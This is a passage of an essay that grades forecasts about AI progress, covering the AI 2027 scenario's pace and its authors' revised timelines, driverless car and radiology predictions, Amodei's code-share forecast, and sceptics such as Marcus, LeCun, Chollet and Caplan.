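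Among the test scores, the one that fell furthest short of the scenario's predictions was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the AI Digest forecasters also mispredicted progress. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, for a multiplier of about 0.2. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace, though the group doubted that any company had carried out a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

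AI's speedup of AI research was well behind the scenario, in which AI makes research on AI software go 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The AI Futures Project had started from too high an estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Soon after the scenario was published, METR released a randomized trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The group then lowered its estimate for early 2025, and by the end of the year it thought the speedup had only reached the scenario's starting level. It says this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh.

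A bad starting estimate and slow progress affect later dates differently. If AI was six months behind the scenario on the first day and then progressed at the predicted pace, every later event should come six months late. If AI instead progresses at only a fraction of the predicted pace, the delay is longer for later events. The scenario was wrong about the level of the speedup, but that error alone is a poor reason to multiply the time left until every remaining event.

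The group judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. Coding agents were useful, expensive and sometimes embarrassing, as predicted. In the scenario, however, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, while the leading American companies were actually within about two months of each other. Some of the correct predictions were easy. For example, the scenario has AI companies writing down the principles their models should follow, which they were already doing when it came out.

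### Two results for the time horizon

The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which of two curves counts as the forecast. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch (2025) built a simulation of when superhuman coders would arrive. The group later shared a graph of how the time horizon would grow if those coders arrived in March 2027, as in the AI 2027 scenario. The graph contained an error, and its curve rose faster at first than a typical run of the simulation with that arrival date. By the end of 2025, the time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve and 1.04 times the pace of the typical run.

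The higher figure is fairer for judging the simulation, and the lower one for judging what readers saw. Even 1.04 is only modest support for the scenario, because a curve that rises more slowly at first has to climb more steeply later to reach the same point in March 2027. In the typical run, the 80% time horizon reached about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR measured just over three hours in May 2026. Reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or one about every six weeks. Kokotajlo's own estimate that spring was one doubling every four months.

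### Stretching the timetable

A pace multiplier of 0.65 makes the remaining time 1/0.65, or about 1.54, times as long, so two years becomes just over three. At 0.75, two years becomes two years and eight months. The group counts from April 2025 (2025.25). The story's rapid progress begins 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027, and the end of 2027 is 2.75 years from the starting point. At a pace of 0.75, the start of rapid progress moves to 2025.25 + 1.75/0.75, or about 2027.6.

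| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| As in the scenario | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 0.75 | About August 2027 | About December 2028 |
| 0.65 | About December 2027 | About June 2029 |

Small choices also affect the projected date for automated coding. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, counting to March 2027, when the scenario's superhuman coder arrives, instead of to January 2027 moves that date from December 2027 to spring 2028.

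The AI Futures Project did not treat the stretched dates as its forecast. Applying a constant multiplier means assuming that progress will keep the same pace relative to the scenario, and the group expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. When its model included this slowdown, the period from automated coding to superintelligence ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The model left out AI's help in designing better hardware, and including it would make the dates earlier. A pace measured in 2025, when AI was contributing little to research, can't show how much progress will speed up once AI contributes a lot.

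The group's forecasters gave the method little weight. In February their medians for full coding automation were 2029 and the early 2030s, later than the method implied. In August the method gave a date of mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast by one month in response.

### Later, then earlier

The authors' own dates moved much further than the grades did, and during 2025 they moved later. In April, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. By August it was the end of 2029, and by the following January it was December 2030. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2033 in July, after corrections to the simulation and METR's trial with developers, and then to 2035 in November. At the end of the year, the group replaced its simulation with the one in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later. Much of the change came from assuming that AI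 would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

Several newspapers then reported that the group had pushed back the date of its predicted catastrophe. According to the AI Futures Project, the articles wrongly compared an old mode with new medians. It said that the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* also wrongly implied that it had been confident of 2027, and that several outlets attributed the default forecast on its website to Kokotajlo, though it used Lifland's numbers. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode prominently.

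Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, which are still large changes for nine months. In April 2025 Kokotajlo thought AGI was a little over three years away, and by January 2026 he thought it was almost five years away.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. The table gives median dates for the "Automated Coder," the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

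| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to new time horizon measurements. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from five and a half months to four and, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

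By August the group had a second way to estimate the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that the gain over working without AI (the speedup minus 1) doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubled every five months, and that a company could do without its programmers at a speedup of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

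The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of 4, while a later METR study found as little as 1.04. METR considered its figure too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With everything else unchanged, a starting figure of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

A third method extrapolated the growth of AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates once built into the full model, which gave Kokotajlo some confidence. But the same people had chosen the numbers for all three, and the group conceded that they may have unconsciously favored ones that fit their existing views. The range of forecast dates also remained very wide. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

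### The 2026 grades

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation," had held up well. The next section, "China Wakes Up," had not, because the Chinese government did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects. But in the scenario, Chinese models were about six months behind OpenBrain's in mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project estimated the real gap at about seven months.

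In November the AI R&D speedup, which had been the measure furthest behind the scenario, moved ahead of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this speedup put events five months ahead of the scenario. Their model had made such a large speedup very unlikely, so the cautious assumption that had pushed their dates back in December 2025 now looked wrong.

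They revised their forecasts within days. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. After a year and a half of revisions, their forecasts were close to the original timetable again.

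This grade depends on evidence that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI's share is 80% throughout that range, AI contributes a speedup of about 1.2 to 2.4 times.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to think that the share credited to AI was too high. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses another researcher's model to estimate that if this computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help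 from AI.

Tadepalli also doubts the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, which reached 12x in October. Even a 7x speedup would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply a speedup of about 1.3x, but they were comparing the newest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so this figure excludes whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. The true speedup probably lies between the two companies' figures, so it is unclear whether events are ahead of the scenario or behind it.

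### Grading one's own forecast

The AI Futures Project wrote the forecast, chose the measures and decided how to average them. Its August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had scored poorly. It also left out the computing predictions for late 2025 and the one for China's largest AI company. Removing old predictions is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but removing a low score raises the average even if the pace hasn't changed. The rise from 65% to a range of 70% to 90% therefore can't all be attributed to faster progress.

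The measure with the largest error in August was public concern about AI, which a survey showed had not increased. The AI Futures Project wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, since people did seem to be paying more attention. There is a good argument for excluding public concern, because it does not make AI advance faster, but a forecaster's doubts about a measure are less persuasive when they come after a bad result.

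On the other hand, the group often graded itself harshly. It preferred the average that gave the lowest figure, published its calculations and disclosed the error in its graph. In February it listed what it would check at the end of 2026, including $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation for the leading company, which limits its ability to pick favorable measures later. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was slightly more favorable than the group's own first grade. It found that the predictions for August had come true by the end of September. A one-month delay over about five months means that progress was roughly 0.8 times as fast as the scenario predicted.

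More seriously, even an independent grader cannot yet test the central claim. The scenario's first two years mostly continue trends visible in April 2025, and the leap from automated coding to superintelligence comes afterwards. As Tadepalli points out, people who expect AGI much later often accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that AI could then master every other field so quickly, because it would still need data from those fields. Someone with that view could have made much the same predictions for 2025 and 2026 as Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

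## Predictions about AI at work: driverless cars, radiologists and written code

*AI 2027* mostly describes work inside a single AI company. To predict how AI will affect ordinary jobs, forecasters must also consider whether employers, customers and regulators will accept it once it works. Carmakers promised driverless cars by about 2020. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to overtake radiologists by 2021. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025. People who grade forecasts usually list all three as failures, but some of these verdicts depend heavily on what the grader counts.

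### Driverless cars by 2021

Ford said in an August 2016 press release, reprinted by Electrek (2016), that it would have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car for ride-sharing in 2021. BMW and Volvo were aiming for the same year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*. The table also lists promises by Elon Musk of Tesla and John Zimmer of the ride-hailing company Lyft, most of which appear in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*.

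| Made in | Forecaster | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk | Complete autonomy | 2017 |
| 2016 | Ford | Driverless cars for ride-sharing, in high volume | 2021 |
| 2016 | BMW and Volvo | Driverless cars | 2021 |
| 2016 | Zimmer | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars | 2021 |
| 2016 | Zimmer | Private car ownership almost over | 2025 |
| 2019 | Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 |

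All six deadlines passed without the promised result. By the start of 2026, Ford, BMW and Volvo had not run taxis in the United States with only passengers in the car. Only three companies had: Alphabet's Waymo, Amazon's Zoox, and General Motors' Cruise, which had already closed.

Reuters' *Factbox-Elon Musk's late and unfulfilled Tesla promises* (2025) traces Musk's promise of self-driving cars back to 2015, when he expected autonomous cars within three years. In 2019 he predicted some form of full self-driving by that December, adding, "That is not a question mark," and he made a similar year-end prediction every year through 2023.

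AI Impacts showed that a reasonable forecaster can keep giving the same distance to AGI if its arrival depends on an unpredictable discovery. That defense doesn't help Musk much. If each of Musk's five forecasts had a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of all five failing would be only about 1 in 32, and Musk claimed that each was far more likely than 50%.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought at the time that such dates were much too early. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. The table compares four of these predictions, taken from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), with the service available by late 2026.

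| Driverless taxi service | Brooks: no earlier than | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed stops and other restrictions | 2021 | Running in San Francisco by 2023, with remote human help |
| In 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed this number in 2026 |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet |
| In one major US city, with pickup and drop-off anywhere in the area | 2032 | Waymo had something close to it in San Francisco by the start of 2025 |

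Brooks did far better than the executives. The prediction about ten cities, made when Ford was still promising high volume by 2021, was off by about a year. But Brooks's wording made the predictions easier to get right. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event comes in 2028, in 2090 or never, and wrong only if it comes before 2028. Brooks doesn't take full advantage of this. One prediction was that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027, and Brooks marks it as too early because their share is still far below that.

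Whether Brooks's 2032 date is wrong depends on the definition of "driverless." People in remote centers advise Waymo's cars when they get stuck, so Brooks does not accept that the cars are driverless. By that standard, his date has not yet been proved wrong. Judged by the rides passengers can buy, it would be about seven years too late.

The same standard makes the executives' predictions look worse. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions by major executives, taken from 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in Brooks's judgment none has come true, even late. If cars that have remote help counted, a few of the predictions might have come true, but still after their deadlines.

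California's regulator publishes figures on how often the cars need this help. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. At least about 96 in 100 rides had no such stop. Brooks had written in January that cars were believed to need help every few miles. The two figures may not be comparable, since a car might receive advice without stopping. But if the regulator's count is close to complete, Brooks's standard excludes cars that do nearly all their driving without help.

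### Driverless service in late 2026

Waymo was operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026, according to Hong (2026) in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. In February it served six metropolitan areas and planned to expand to more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. It had added about nine by October, so this forecast also looks too early. But Brooks had expected it to reach ten US cities in 2026.

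Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo's cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week without a driver in the second quarter, while Tesla's best week up to mid-October came to 558,000 miles. Musk promised about a million robotaxis for 2020, and Tesla now has more than 1,300, according to the crowd-sourced count in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

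Waymo has been logging driverless miles since 2020, so cars could drive themselves on some streets at about the time the carmakers had promised. Six years later, most Americans still can't hail one. Accurate forecasts in 2016 would have given very different dates for the first driverless ride and for mass production, but the executives gave the date of the first ride for both.

### Hinton and the radiologists

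In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, would outperform radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. A projection published in 2025 shows the supply growing another 26% by 2055, with a shortage throughout.

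Hinton's remark combined a prediction with advice to stop training radiologists, and the number of radiologists employed since then is evidence only about the advice. The advice was bad, because a doctor who started five years of specialist training in 2016 would have qualified in 2021, into a profession that was short of staff.

Hinton predicted that machines would read images better than radiologists. Programs now help radiologists check mammograms and flag suspected strokes, but they are typically built to detect one condition or a few, whereas a radiologist is expected to notice whatever is wrong. Beating radiologists at one of these tasks would therefore not fulfill the prediction as Hinton worded it. Growth in the number of radiologists doesn't refute it, because employment can rise even when machines do part of the job better.

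Suppose that radiologists spend 60% of their time reading images and the rest performing procedures and advising other doctors. If AI cuts the reading time in half, a patient who used to take an hour takes 42 minutes, and each radiologist can handle 1.43 times as many patients. Hospitals will need fewer radiologists only if the number of patients grows by less than 43%. Cheaper and faster scans may well lead doctors to order more. Hinton needed to forecast the demand for scans and the rest of the job, as well as the technology, to conclude that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read images better.

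### Amodei and the code

In March 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Keenable and AI Forecast Ledger both grade the 90% forecast as a miss. According to Keenable, later estimates at major companies put the share written by AI at only 25% to 30%.

The forecast came true late at Amodei's company, Anthropic. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

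| Whose code | Share written by AI | Verdict on "90% in three to six months" |
|---|---|---|
| Major companies | About 25–30%, in estimates made after the forecast | Missed by a wide margin |
| Anthropic | Over 90% in September 2026 | Reached within 18 months |

Anthropic may have passed 90% before September, so it took at most 18 months. Amodei's outer limit was six months, which makes the pace multiplier at least 0.33. The forecast has no multiplier yet for code in general, because nobody has shown that AI writes 90% of it. The estimates for major companies are older than Anthropic's figure, and AI has improved since, so the true gap between Anthropic and other companies is probably smaller than the gap in the table.

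Anthropic is close to the best case for such a forecast because it makes one of the leading programming models, its engineers know how to use it, and its management needs no persuading. People who work at the front of a technology know what it can do, but they are badly placed to judge how typical their own workplace is. Amodei saw this company every day and may have expected others to follow sooner than they did.

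The percentage is also easy to mistake for the share of work that AI has taken over. If programmers at a company write 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 more, AI writes 90% of the code, but the programmers still write as much as before. Companies also differ on whether code that AI suggests and a programmer then edits counts as written by AI.

Even at Anthropic, where AI writes 90% of the code, METR's October assessment implied that AI was making research progress only about 1.7 times as fast, not ten times. People still have to decide what to build, check the results and wait for experiments to finish. These tasks limit overall speed, just as procedures and consultations do for radiologists.

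### Between a working system and a working service

Rare cases are the main reason driverless cars took longer than the executives expected. Musk understood this problem in May 2017, when he predicted that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years but pointed out that nobody would be comfortable doing so in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. A 99.9% success rate would be nearly perfect on a benchmark, but Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, so the same rate would mean about 51 failures a day there.

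Some rare cases affect a whole fleet at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo suspended the service. The company had handled smaller power cuts with the same procedure, so its earlier record gave little warning of this failure.

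Other cases are too odd for anyone to list in advance. Brooks describes an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck on a steep, narrow street, with a nine-foot load sticking out over the truck's lift. Brooks stood in the car's way to protect the delivery driver. A human motorist would have understood that the truck wasn't going to move and turned around. Michie made much the same point in 1973 with the example of the trip to the tobacconist.

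Removing the driver also makes a company responsible for crashes across its entire fleet, whereas a human driver is usually responsible for their own. One of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was not fully open about its safety problems. Cruise had a technical lead, having been the first company to offer a regular driverless service in the center of a major city, but General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later.

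Regulators also decide where the cars may go. Most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which Kothari attributes to looser rules, and Waymo needed approval from California's regulator in August 2026 before expanding to Sacramento and San Diego. Companies add delays of their own. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride, months after the first passengers rode there.

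Driving is also only part of a taxi driver's job. Drivers close doors that passengers leave open, clean the seats, refuel the car and deal with breakdowns. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 a time to visit stranded cars and fix small problems such as open doors, and other staff clean and charge the fleet. These costs reduce the saving from removing the driver, as do miles driven without a passenger, which made up nearly half of Waymo's mileage in California in the third quarter. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

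Only some of these delays bear on when AGI will arrive. HLMI only has to be feasible, so a missing permit does not postpone it. Rare cases that a machine can't handle do postpone it, because the machine can't yet do the job. The driverless record therefore gives some reason to move AGI estimates later, but by less than the five or more years that mass service has trailed the carmakers' promises. A forecast of AI's effect on jobs should allow for all of the delay.

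### How much to discount company leaders

Leaders of AI companies were the main exception to the underestimates that Todd found in recent forecasts, as they expected slightly too much. Todd thinks anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months "would have done pretty well." This range corresponds to a pace multiplier between 0.33 and 1. Amodei's forecast about code barely fits the range for Anthropic's code and doesn't fit it for code in general.

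Todd's rule is a rough impression of the past year and a half, drawn mostly from forecasts about what AI can do. It would have failed badly for driverless cars. In February 2018, Musk thought a Tesla could probably drive itself from coast to coast within three months, or six at most. Eighteen months later, no Tesla had done so. Eight years after a list of driverless car predictions was compiled, Brooks still marked every executive's prediction on it as unmet.

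Lists of failed predictions make the track record of AI forecasts look much worse than Todd does. Of the 44 predictions in Keenable's collection, 42 expected too much. But the collection contains only predictions whose deadlines passed unmet, so it leaves out most forecasts that expected an advance later than it came. The researchers' forecast of a Millennium Prize solution in 2054, for example, would not appear in it because that date hasn't passed. The list is good evidence that prominent people, especially Musk, often promise too much, but it can't show whether forecasts in general lean that way.

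Executives have a reason to promise early dates, which attract investors and staff and sometimes sell the product directly. Brooks notes that many Tesla buyers paid in advance for self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis. Executives may also face little penalty for being wrong. When investors sued over Musk's dates, a federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery."

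That motive doesn't show that any particular date is wrong, and some of the executives backed their dates with money. *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021* (Korosec, 2016) reports that Ford put $75 million into a maker of laser sensors when it set its 2021 target, so Ford may have believed a date that was too early. Executives also see their company's unreleased systems before anyone else does, which may be why the AI leaders' recent forecasts have been closer to what happened than those of better-calibrated outsiders.

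How much to discount a claim therefore depends on what kind of claim it is. When an executive promises that a system will be able to do something within six months, Todd's rule suggests allowing for a delay of up to about a year. For promises about how many people will use the system, the likely delay is longer and much less certain. Anthropic's figure for September instead describes something that has already happened. It comes from a securities filing, where false statements carry legal penalties, so it is more trustworthy than a remark in an interview, although the company still chose what to count.

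### Revenue and the wider economy

AI companies' revenue, one measure of use, grew faster than nearly all forecasters expected, including those who made bold predictions about test scores. A customer can start using a chatbot or a programming assistant within minutes, on a computer they already own, and can correct its mistakes before they do any harm. A robotaxi company has to buy cars, obtain permits and handle every mistake on a public road. Forecasters who expected software to spread as slowly as driverless cars would have greatly underestimated revenue.

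Faster revenue growth can still have a small effect on the economy. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year, around 0.3% of an American economy worth more than $30 trillion. Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Even in his March 2025 article on the chance of AGI by 2030, Todd wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while."

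People who expected AI to improve slowly made the same forecast about the economy as Todd did, so the forecast's success gives little reason to prefer their view of AGI to his.

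## Predictions of what AI would not do

Sceptics have also forecast what AI would fail to do. Saying that AI will not pass an exam is as much a forecast as saying that it will, so the same standard should apply to both. Sceptical forecasts come in three kinds, which differ in how they can be checked.

| Claim | What would prove it wrong | What would prove it right |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can do this | One machine that does it | Nothing observable, since a later machine might do it |
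| This method cannot do it | A system that does it and that everyone agrees uses only this method | Nothing observable, since a bigger version might do it |
| No machine will do it by this date | A machine that does it in time | The date passing |

Taube's argument from Gödel's theorem was about all machines, and Dreyfus often worded his claims that broadly too. Events can refute an undated claim of this kind but never confirm it, yet its author may take credit for every year that passes without a refutation.

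### Marcus and the wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay whose title, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), is the best-known sceptical claim of recent years. Marcus argued that deep learning copes badly with anything unlike its training data. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story in which somebody accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Marcus also pointed to a contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, in which a program built on explicit rules had beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He wanted hybrids that combined neural networks with such rules.

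The "wall" was a limit to scaling. OpenAI researchers had found that language models got steadily better at predicting text as developers trained them on more of it. Marcus replied that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that the trend was only an observed pattern that might stop. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits."

Gary Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* gave no date and no test for its forecast. If the wall meant that scores would stop rising, Marcus was badly wrong, because the best score on the MATH benchmark jumped to 50% three months later. But he later told *Communications of the ACM* that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and that claim remains unsettled. At the start of 2025, in *Review of past predictions*, he wrote that his forecast about pure scaling running out appeared to have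 come true, citing recent comments from people in the industry. If he had predicted in early 2022 that no neural network would score above 30% on MATH by the end of 2023, it would have been clear by the summer of 2022 that he was wrong.

Marcus has also published lists of questions that the latest model at the time got wrong. According to the LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, GPT-3 could answer most of the questions that GPT-2 had failed, and GPT-4 could answer most of a later list of 15 that GPT-3 had failed. The lists showed weaknesses in the models he tested but were poor evidence about the next model. Marcus nonetheless treated the GPT-2 failures as a clear sign that the field should consider investing in other approaches.

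### LeCun and the pushed table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no text explains that an object lying on a table moves when you push the table. He said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Within about a year, language models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object. A model could have learned the answer from the text of his remark, but later models also solve new variations on the problem, so memorization doesn't explain their success.

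LeCun's general argument is that text carries too little information about the physical world. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* reports LeCun's calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibers, each carrying about one byte a second, so the two eyes have delivered about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. A large language model is trained on about that much text, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

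The calculation compares amounts of data, not how much can be learned from them. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats what they saw the second before, while text condenses what people have noticed. People born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn how objects behave. Developers also now train models on images and video, so a limit on learning from text alone would not apply to today's systems.

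In April 2026 LeCun still held that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He may be right about that, but he was wrong about the one example that anyone could check.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a test called ARC in 2019. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to work out what turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet thought language models would do badly because they mostly reuse patterns from training, and each puzzle needs a new one. His prediction held for five years, and by his account GPT-4o still scored only about 5% in 2024.

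That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% with a very large amount of computing power. Chollet accepted this as a breakthrough, though not as AGI. He also suggested that o3 was more than a larger language model, because it seemed to search through many lines of reasoning for each puzzle. If so, his claim about language models still held, but anyone who had taken it to mean that AI would struggle with the puzzles for a long time was wrong.

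Chollet then made a forecast that was easier to grade, suggesting that o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the test. When that version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, the leading models scored in the low single digits. Scores on the new version also rose quickly, and in February 2026 Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

### What counts as the same method

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers in March 2025. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The question Chollet raised about o3 also affects how to read this result, because the prediction is about a method and the respondents may not all have had the same one in mind.

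Since then, developers have added several methods to training larger models on more text. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. They also let models run for longer before answering and give them tools, such as the ability to write and run programs. In March 2025, Todd named four sources of progress and expected all of them to keep working through 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, more computing power when answering, and software that lets a model act as an agent.

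All four existed when the survey came out. A researcher who took "current approaches" to mean larger models trained on more text can attribute the progress since then to something else. A researcher who included reinforcement learning should probably have become less confident. The 76% figure combines answers based on both definitions, so later systems neither confirm nor refute it.

Marcus has counted some of this progress as support for his own view. In *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that models do better when they can use the programming language Python, which works by explicit rules. One reader thought this looked "like a surrender," since by that standard the big AI companies had been proving Marcus right since 2022. Marcus deserves some credit for calling for hybrids before they were common. But the network writes the Python itself, and it learned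 to do so from examples, as supporters of deep learning had hoped.

The survey's majority could also be right without AGI being far away. If AGI needs one more idea, the distance depends on how soon somebody has that idea, which the survey question didn't cover.

### Caplan's exam bet

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would consistently earn A's on his midterms by January 30, 2029. ChatGPT had earned a D on the midterm from his fall 2022 labor economics course. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by the 2029 deadline and grade it as he would a student. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins if it earns an A or A− on at least five of the six, and he can appeal to another economist if an exam or its grading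 seems unfair.

Caplan argued from a base rate, estimating that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. One of his readers replied that a forecaster who always says no will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

GPT-4 took the same midterm about three months later and scored 73 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As in six would be 7/64, or about 11%, so he was a strong favorite to win the bet. After GPT-4's result he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%, which implies that the AI had roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam.

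Caplan first wondered whether his blog post had ended up in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 then earned an A on a different exam, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. The bet runs until 2029, but he has almost certainly lost it. In early 2025 a prediction market gave him a 7% chance of winning.

That figure appears on a page about another bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, in which Barnett took the sceptical side. One of the two bettors admits there to having missed that they would lose if past trends continued.

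### Schmidt's mathematicians

Marcus's "pure fantasy" reply to Eric Schmidt can be graded only against what Schmidt said. In a podcast interview on July 17, 2025, Schmidt said AI "world class mathematicians" would likely emerge within one year, and world-class AI programmers within one or two, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). This is probably the forecast Marcus meant, but Schmidt had made a bolder one that spring. In *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore*, he said the industry believed that within a year AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics and replace the vast majority of programmers, but the prediction about programmers was wrong.

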